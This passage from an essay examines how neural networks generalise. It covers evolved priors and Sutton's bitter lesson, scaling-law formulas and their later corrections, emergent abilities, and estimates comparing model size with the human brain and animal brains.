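People don't start from nothing either. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have "core knowledge", a few systems for representing objects, the actions of agents, number and space. In an experiment by Philip Kellman and Spelke (1983), four-month-old babies watched a rod move back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies had lost interest, the experimenters showed them either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, which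 suggests that they had taken the moving ends for a single object and were surprised to see two.

This does not show that the expectation is present at birth. When Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with newborns in 1990, the babies looked longer at the whole rod. Babies may learn to see the rod as whole in their first months, or the ability may develop without much learning. Animal studies provide better evidence, because experimenters can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. Chicks that grew up with a partly hidden triangle later preferred a whole triangle to one with a gap, although they had never seen a whole one.

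The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals learn quickly because evolution has already shaped much of their brains' wiring. He also showed that the genome can't contain a full wiring diagram of the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has at least 10^14 connections, and it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 10^11 neurons each one targets. A full diagram would therefore need at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must instead supply general rules for wiring, and development and experience must supply the rest.

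Evolved priors support Dreyfus and Dreyfus in one way, since they explain why people with different experiences generalise alike. But they are a problem for the claim that a network with a built-in bias has only its designer's intelligence. A baby's genes prepare it to see objects, yet we still regard its intelligence as its own. The same can be true of a network if its bias leaves it able to adapt, as a general bias can.

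### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) warns engineers against trying to give networks the head start that evolution may have given people. He argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but later holds them back, and that methods that use more computation eventually win. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers gave up hand-designed features such as edges.

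Sutton concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods", general ways of finding structure. He would leave out concepts such as space, objects, other agents and symmetries, which are close to Spelke's list of what infants have.

His examples support a preference for general methods, but they don't show that a learner can do without bias. By his own account, modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. The chess and Go programs had the rules and a definition of winning. He also picks cases in which computing power or data kept growing. Where data stay scarce, a built-in assumption can help a great deal, as it did for the molecules that Wilson describes. Animals evolved under a similar constraint, because they couldn't survive if they needed a huge number of examples to recognise a predator.

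In the 2025 interview, Sutton made a stronger claim about networks themselves, telling Patel that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well". If a problem has only one solution, he said, training finds it, but this doesn't count as generalisation. If it has several, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that works on new cases. He said that when networks do generalise well, researchers have tried different designs until one did. Dreyfus and Dreyfus made the same complaint in 1992, saying that the few success stories came from training many networks and publicising the best.

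This claim is too strong for familiar data. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even a perceptron, whose design contains no assumptions about images, did far better than chance on new photographs. Some of the preference for good solutions must therefore come from something more general than a well-chosen design, such as the bias towards simple functions, which may not come only from gradient descent.

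Sutton's claim is more convincing for unfamiliar data, where the BERT runs differed mostly by chance. Trying many designs doesn't solve this problem unless researchers choose the right unfamiliar cases on which to compare them.

### How much has to come first?

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a learner needs some bias, that the bias must be human-like, and that it must precede all learning.

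A learner provably needs some bias to generalise, and neither Sutton's examples nor the success of language models contradicts this. But the bias can be as weak as a preference for simple functions. With suitable data, a network with that preference can learn that shape matters for identifying birds and fever for diagnosing a disease, without having either fact built in.

Whether the bias must be human-like depends on what makes an answer right. AlphaZero plays better than any human without sharing a human sense of which moves look natural, because the rules of chess decide who wins. But if someone asks a network to schedule a meeting with "my team", the right answer depends on what people would understand by the phrase. Dreyfus and Dreyfus are correct that in such cases the network must share our sense of what is reasonable. They gave no good evidence that this requires a humanlike brain,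 body and upbringing, and language models now share much of that sense without them.

A network needs some bias about what is relevant before it starts learning, but most of what it later treats as relevant can come from earlier tasks or from text. It needs some bias at the start because even the first training step changes its answers to cases it hasn't seen, and its architecture and starting parameters determine how those answers change. Nobody knows how little initial bias is enough. For comparison, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, including the instructions for building the rest of the body as well as the brain.

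## How much does generalisation improve as networks grow?

A network needs enough data to learn what is relevant and enough parameters to store what it learns. Since 2020, researchers have measured the effect of each using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a network's error as a function of its parameters, data or training compute. These formulas describe average error over the training distribution, and a lower average doesn't guarantee better answers to unfamiliar questions.

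### Two formulas for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages. When data were plentiful and training ran almost until the loss stopped falling, the loss closely followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, so the loss falls by about 5 per cent. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,100 times as many parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence to its range rather than its exponent. It holds over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small, cheap networks to predict how well a very expensive one will do.

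Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the trend must eventually flatten. According to this formula, a large enough network would have a loss close to zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a lower limit. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

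L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the unpredictability of text itself. The second is the extra loss of a network that has only N parameters, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited sample, mostly in a single pass. The formula assumes that the last two terms don't affect each other.

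Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. This factor is far smaller than 9,100 because the second term is only a small part of a large network's loss, and adding parameters doesn't change the other two terms.

The two groups also gave conflicting advice on how to use ten times as much compute. Kaplan's team recommended a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested its recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

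### What later work corrected

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the disagreement came from the parameters Kaplan's team left out. In a network with 10 million other parameters, the omitted ones make up about half the total, but in a very large network their share is negligible. When Pearce and Song adjusted Hoffmann's formula to count parameters as Kaplan's team had, and applied it to the same range of small networks, they got nearly the same advice as Kaplan's team.

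Hoffmann's formula had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the third term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Their corrected formula is

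L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

Under the corrected formula, halving the second term takes about 7.3 times as many parameters. The recommended ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches how Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla. The original formula implied about 70. The table shows the corrected formula's predictions for four networks.

| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
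|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's size, same data | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited size, same data | unlimited | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.08 | 1.89 |

Even a network of unlimited size, trained on Chinchilla's data, would have a loss only 4 per cent lower than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.9 per cent (geometric mean), and the unlimited network would give it 15.1 per cent.

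Larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. By the corrected formula, a network with 1 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.25, while one with 10 billion needs only about 41 billion. This is a large gain in sample efficiency, but it too is measured on text similar to the training data.

Most researchers still use a formula of this type with constants fitted to their own data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for example, fitted it to the web collection C4 and got an exponent of 0.353 for both parameters and data. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues dropped the assumption that the two terms are independent, because they found that increasing size and data together helps more than the separate gains would suggest. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding the lower limit. For runs larger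 than any used in the fit, this reduced the average prediction error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on their own models, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on another group's.

Any such formula becomes less reliable when researchers extend it far beyond the networks they have trained. Mlodozeniec and Frei (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026) searched for curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's curve. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. More careful fitting narrows the range but does not remove it. On artificial data, two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

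### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Scaling laws predict loss on text like the training text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, and the loss there fell in parallel with the loss on the original kind of text. This resembles the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for images. However, books and Wikipedia are ordinary English, and an average over all their words can hide a large change in one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on adding in base 9, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero. Its average loss then falls by only 0.0005, whereas Kaplan's team estimated that using a different random seed changes the loss by about 0.02.

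In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described many skills that seemed to change abruptly with size. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters did arithmetic with small numbers very poorly, but accuracy rose sharply at around that size.

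Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. As accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of correct answers goes from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, it improved much more smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

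This explanation accounts for many of the jumps, but an answer with only four correct digits is still useless to someone who needs the right total. The explanation may also not cover every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used a continuous score. A model could also improve smoothly on a task by memorising more cases or by learning a general rule, so settling this dispute would not show whether larger models generalise better to unfamiliar tasks.

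### Equal loss, different behaviour

Two models can have the same loss on familiar text and still respond differently to an unfamiliar prompt. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues demonstrated this in *Position* (2024) with the language AⁿBⁿ, whose strings obey two rules: the numbers of A's and B's match, and no A follows a B. The prompt ABAA breaks the second rule, but a model can still obey the first by adding two B's. No training string begins this way, so how the model continues the prompt doesn't affect its loss.

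Reizinger and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, a transformer completed unfamiliar prompts with equal numbers of A's and B's 43.7 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 random seeds. They trained two others with extra examples of unfamiliar prompts, one to encourage equal numbers and the other to discourage them. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but their success rates on unfamiliar prompts differed greatly.

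They also proved that for any model capable of in-context learning, there is another model with an average loss arbitrarily close to the first's that gives wrong answers to sufficiently long prompts of solved examples. The two models differ only on those prompts, which are so improbable in training that they barely affect the average. The proof constructs the second model deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would ever produce such a model.

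Experimental evidence from ordinary training is mixed on whether size helps beyond lowering the loss. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, which suggests that size matters mainly because it lowers the loss. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a benefit from size even when the loss hardly changed. The models were trained on simplified artificial text until their loss had almost reached its minimum, and larger ones still did better when adapted to new tasks. If this also happens with real text, a scaling law could understate the benefit of size as well as overstate it.

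### Larger networks on real tables

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained 95,700 perceptrons on eight datasets of business and weather records, which allow a direct comparison of familiar and shifted data. The networks came in 11 widths, from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters, and learned from 10,000 to about 10 million examples. For each width and amount of data, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate and penalty on large parameters.

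Each network was tested on records from the training period that had been held back, and on records that differed from the training data in a way that occurs in practice. The flight-delay networks, for example, were trained on data from 2016 to 2022 and tested on data from 2024, with data from 2023 used to choose the settings.

Larger networks did better on familiar records for almost all the datasets, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On shifted records, more data still helped, but more parameters brought little or no consistent gain. Networks with about 100,000 parameters were large enough to get the best result on most datasets. A larger network can presumably learn finer patterns, such as a particular airline's delays on one route in 2019. These patterns improve predictions for other flights in that period but may no longer hold in 2024.

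When the researchers chose the settings using familiar records, training on more than about a million examples kept improving the perceptrons on familiar records but made them worse on shifted ones for several datasets, including weather and flight delays. This mostly did not happen when the researchers chose the settings using shifted records.

The networks in this study are tiny by current standards and each learned a single task, so the results may not carry over to a language model trained on text about thousands of subjects. The study is still the best evidence here on the effect of size, because Rubachev and colleagues varied size and data separately and tuned each network.

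### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke offer a possible explanation for why networks need so many parameters. Zhang and colleagues' construction shows that about n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input.

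The proof relies on the fact that a smooth function on a high-dimensional sphere is almost constant over most of the sphere. Leaving out constants, the probability that the function differs noticeably from its average at a random point is about e^(−d/L²). To fit the noise in n labels, the function must differ from its average at many of the n points, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

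MNIST has 60,000 training images (n) of 784 pixels each (d), so n × d is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks to withstand tiny changes to the images designed to cause errors. Accuracy on the altered images jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising until about 3 million. These parameter counts are about 0.4 and 6 per cent of n × d. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that networks need fewer parameters than n × d because the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways and few of the labels are noisy.

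For the full ImageNet dataset, with 14 million images of about 150,000 numbers each, the same percentages give about 9 to 130 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion. This is an extrapolation from one small dataset, not part of the theorem.

The theorem gives a necessary condition for smoothness, so a large network can meet it and still not be smooth. It also applies only to networks that fit their noisy training labels more closely than the true rule does. Chinchilla has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, far too few to fit its training text that closely, so the theorem does not imply that language models need to be larger.

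The theorem does not address distribution shift either. A smooth classifier gives similar outputs for a photograph and a slightly altered copy, but it can still classify birds by their backgrounds, and so may misclassify them when the backgrounds change. Double descent, another reason for making networks larger, also concerns error on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

### Rare cases and fine detail

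Vitaly Feldman (2020) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why a network may need to store individual examples. He considers data made up of many subgroups, some so rare that they appear only once in training. A learner can't tell whether such an example is an error or the only representative of a real subgroup. Feldman proves that if enough of the data belong to rare subgroups, a learner that doesn't fit these single examples will make more errors on new cases than one that does.

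Suppose a network learns to identify birds from 10,000 photographs, and a quarter of all birds belong to 2,500 rare varieties, each making up one bird in 10,000. About 920 of these varieties will appear exactly once in the training set. If the network ignores those photographs and gets the varieties wrong, it will misidentify about 9.2 per cent of all new birds, which it could have identified by memorising one photograph of each variety.

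Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea on real photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They identified the training images that a network classified correctly only if it had trained on them. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new photographs more than removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

This is a good reason to use a larger network, which can store more such cases without losing the general rule. Feldman's theorem assumes that test cases come from the training distribution, but the argument extends to one kind of shift, in which the rare varieties become more common. If they become twice as common, ignoring those 920 examples lowers accuracy by 18.4 percentage points instead of 9.2. Memorising the examples doesn't help with a variety that never appeared in training.

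In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan relate the exponent of a scaling law to the number of independent ways the data vary. If the data lie on a surface of dimension d, a network with N parameters can divide that surface into about N regions, each roughly N^(−1/d) across. Fitting a straight piece to a smooth curve in each region leaves an error proportional to the square of the region's width. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d). When d is 4, doubling N halves the loss, but when d is 40, halving the loss takes about 1,000 times as many parameters.

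This argument rests on simplifying assumptions and is not a proof for real networks. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement when they trained small networks to imitate other networks, where they could vary the dimension d. For language, the implied d depends heavily on the starting formula. An exponent of 0.076 gives about 53, while 0.34 gives about 12.

Other theories explain the exponent differently. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a language model must represent many more features than it has dimensions, and that interference between features adds a loss proportional to one over the network's width. If depth grows in step with width, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3), an exponent close to Hoffmann's 0.34. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives the exponents from the mixture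 of tasks in the training data.

All three concern error on the training distribution. Dividing the surface more finely makes predictions more accurate where there are data but adds no information about regions without any, as in the earlier example of a network that approximates x² with straight pieces.

### When more parameters help

Larger networks are most likely to handle new cases better when their training data cover the range of possible cases well enough to determine the rule, as the data did for Redhardt and colleagues' perceptrons. When training left out one pair of string operations entirely, even using a network with 3 billion parameters did not make up for the omission.

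Larger models can also be better at learning from their prompts, which matters under distribution shift because the prompt can supply information missing from training. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models' predictions improved faster over the course of a text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, found that solved examples in the prompt often helped larger models more than smaller ones.

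In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues tested whether models can follow examples that contradict their training. They gave models examples with the labels swapped, so that favourable reviews were marked "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models mostly kept using the labels in their ordinary sense, while large ones often followed the swapped labels. Larger models can therefore be better at overriding what they learned in training when the prompt requires it.

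But swapping two labels is a very simple rule, and for years larger language models were hardly better than smaller ones at working out the rules of ARC-AGI puzzles from solved examples. Size doesn't reliably improve learning from examples in other fields either. Rubachev and colleagues also tested pretrained models that take a whole table of examples as their prompt, and the larger versions of one model did not consistently gain more from additional examples than the smaller versions did.

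## How large must a network be to generalise as broadly as a human?

Scaling laws predict loss, but nobody knows what loss a network would need to cope with unfamiliar situations as well as a person does. People who want a figure for size have therefore used the human brain as a reference. Dreyfus and Dreyfus claimed that a network must match the brain's size, among other things, to share our sense of what is reasonable, but they didn't give a number of parameters. Others have estimated the brain's computing speed, its memory and its number of connections, and their figures differ by factors of thousands.

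### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

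The weak step in Moravec's estimate is the multiplication by 100,000. He gives figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, so scaling by neuron count would lower his estimate a hundredfold. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, an earlier estimate that scaled by neuron count came to 10^13. Nothing about the retina shows which ratio is right, or whether the rest of the brain does the same kind of work.

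In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods for estimating this. One method scales up from a part such as the retina, but he gives more weight to another that counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, matching the brain takes roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

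Another of Carlsmith's methods uses physics to limit how many operations the brain could perform per second. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive. He leaves the remaining method, which starts from how much information the brain's parts exchange, for others to check.

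Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10 per cent. Both figures assume the right software, and the minimum could be lower because the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do 4 × 10^17 operations per second in 2020, but nobody knew how to make it behave like a person. Training a network also takes far more computation than using it. One image network Carlsmith mentions took about a billion times as many operations to train as it takes to classify a photograph.

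### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, converted the brain's computing speed into a number of parameters. She wanted to know what it would take to train "transformative" AI, a model whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Such a model would need broad abilities, though not necessarily as broad as a human's.

Cotra assumed that such a model would do about 10^16 operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the designs available in 2020. In typical networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network processes an input. She expected 0.1 to 10 such passes per second to be enough, partly because people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Each parameter would then take part in 0.1 to 1,000 operations per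 second, so a model doing 10^16 would need 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate of brain speed comes largely from multiplying the number of synapses by the operations each one does per second. Cotra then divided this estimate by the operations each parameter does per second. If the two rates are similar, the result must be close to the number of synapses.

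*Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives a lower range of 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters, but the range applies only to tasks the brain can do in a second or less, which leaves out most of what people call thinking.

Cotra also estimated how much computation training would take, using six "anchors". The table follows a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. In the three neural-network anchors, the horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

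| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's work from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | up to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
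| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She reserved the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. Even among those six, the highest median is ten trillion times the lowest.

The biological approach doesn't require a brain-sized network. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the genome anchor implies a model with 400,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's central estimate. The model would make up for its small size with an enormous amount of training, as evolution did.

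The lifetime anchor is about 10^24 operations, which is what a brain does in 32 years at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second. Cotra raised her median far above that, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than nature's. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train the largest PaLM, according to Epoch AI, and that model got most new combinations wrong on one of the tests of formal queries described earlier. If Carlsmith's estimate is about right, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to generalise as broadly as a human with the methods of 2022.

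### Synapses and parameters

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, concludes from the same counts that artificial networks may learn better than brains. Fortune (2023) reports that he put the technology behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion connections and the brain at 100 trillion, yet said that GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. According to Digital Scholarship, he told the interviewer Scott Pelley that this suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

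The comparison supports a claim about how much knowledge fits into a given number of connections. It doesn't show that the network learns more from each page, because GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than any person has read. It also doesn't show that the network generalises better. A memory card can store an encyclopaedia that nobody could memorise, but it can't answer a question that the encyclopaedia doesn't cover. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton acknowledges that nobody knows how a brain gets the information it needs to strengthen or weaken the right connections.

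Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model, allows a more exact comparison because its developer has published its size. It has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, because it sends each token through a small selection of its internal blocks. If the brain has 10^14 synapses, it has 95 times as many connections as the model has parameters, and about 2,000 times as many as the model uses per token. Both ratios are ten times larger if the brain has 10^15 synapses. It isn't clear whether the model's total parameters or those it uses per token make the fairer comparison, since most synapses are also idle at any given moment.

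The ratio changes with the unit of comparison. Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and estimated that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits. A model's parameter is often stored in 16 bits. To compare speeds, suppose Mistral Large 4 produces 100 tokens a second and each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

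| Measure | Brain | Mistral Large 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, against all parameters | 10^14 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 95 |
| Connections, against active parameters | 10^14 | 4.9 × 10^10 | 2,000 |
| Storage, in bits | 4.7 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 28 |
| Operations per second | 10^15 | 10^13 | 100 |

Carlsmith's range for the brain would put the last ratio anywhere from 1 to 10,000, so the model could already be about as fast as a brain, or it could be far slower.

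A synapse may also do more than a parameter. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, predicting its output each millisecond from the signals arriving at its synapses. This took five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

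If a single neuron computes as much as a deep network, counting synapses underestimates the brain's computing power. But thinking may not depend on the exact timing of every signal, in which case much of the neuron's complexity would be unnecessary. Moravec likewise allowed each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he considered probably too few to simulate one, because he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what thousands of neurons do together.

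Counting synapses might instead overstate the brain's effective size. In a discussion of the forum post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, one participant suggests that many synapses have hardly been trained. The participant also suggests that the brain uses the rest inefficiently, because it can't adjust them all together to reduce one overall error, as gradient descent does. Another replies that a language model's parameters also start out random, and asks for evidence. Nobody has measured how many parameters a brain is effectively equivalent to.

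A model can also have as many parameters as the brain has connections without having any of the brain's abilities. In *BaGuaLu* (2022), Ma, He and colleagues described software that could train a model with up to 174 trillion parameters on a Chinese supercomputer. They were demonstrating what the machine could handle, and no one could tell from the number of parameters what such a model would learn.

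### Bees, elephants and whales

Animals let us test whether size is necessary or sufficient for broad generalisation. Giurfa and colleagues (2001) found that honeybees, which have about a million neurons, can learn an abstract relation, although Moravec thought that insects' nervous systems were hardwired from birth. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect*, bees flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, and then chose between two arms of a maze. The arm marked with the same colour led to sugar.

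Bees trained to match colours also chose the matching pattern when they first saw black and white stripes, so they must have learned more than "after blue, choose blue". Bees trained to match smells chose the matching colour, and other bees learned to pick whichever mark was different. In the earlier analysis, networks whose first layers stay fixed could not make this kind of judgement about new pairs, however wide they were.

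The bees may not need a concept of sameness to do this. Cope and colleagues (2018) built a small model of the bee brain whose neurons respond less to a stimulus they have just detected. The model solves the task by learning to approach or avoid any stimulus that produces this weaker response. This explanation also needs only a small network, so it supports the point that a suitable mechanism can generalise widely without many neurons, though it doesn't show that a million neurons could support everything people do.

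Elephants show that having more neurons doesn't guarantee broader generalisation. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human total. Roughly 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain important for coordinating movement. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum too, though the share is smaller. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) puts it at 70 billion out of 86 billion.

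People have more neurons in the cerebral cortex than the elephant had, about 16 billion compared with under 6 billion, but Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion. Researchers count neurons in different ways, and people may underestimate what whales can do. Even so, nobody has found a count of neurons that puts humans first without choosing the brain region or the species to suit the answer.

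Much of human breadth also comes from outside the individual brain. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but none of them could read, do algebra or fly an aeroplane. The language, tools and teaching available to a growing child have changed since then.

### A hundred million words

Children learn from far fewer words than language models do. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

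If the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula holds here, making the network larger would do little to close this gap. After training on 100 million words, or about 130 million tokens, even a network of unlimited size would have a loss of 4.06, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. It would typically give the correct next token a probability of 1.7 per cent, compared with Chinchilla's 13.9 per cent. This is a rough extrapolation, because the formula comes from much longer training runs, mostly with a single pass through the data. But it suggests that current methods fall short of a child's learning for reasons other than the number of parameters.

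The brain also learns from far less data relative to its size. A 13-year-old has about a million synapses for every word heard, whereas developers following Chinchilla's recipe use about 20 tokens for every parameter. By that recipe, a network with one parameter per synapse would need 2 × 10^15 tokens, more than 130 times what Meta used for Llama 3. A brain-sized network trained with today's methods would therefore learn even less like a child than current networks do.

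The BabyLM Challenge, which Warstadt and colleagues helped to organise, tests how much a network can learn from the amount of language a child encounters. Teams trained models on at most 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech and children's books, and could reuse the text as often as they liked. The tests included choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Their advantage came from changes to the architecture and training, not from size. Attempts to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard mostly didn't help.

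This shows that networks can learn a lot about grammar from little text. It doesn't show that they learn as a child does, because the models were not good at everything a 13-year-old can do with language. In the 2024 competition, scores also rose strongly with training computation. The models partly made up for having little text by training repeatedly on the same text, which children do far less.

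A common reply is that words are only a small part of what a child experiences. LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. If the child has been awake for 16,000 hours and two million nerve fibres each carry about one byte per second from the eyes, the total is about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes, roughly twice the size of Llama 3's training text.

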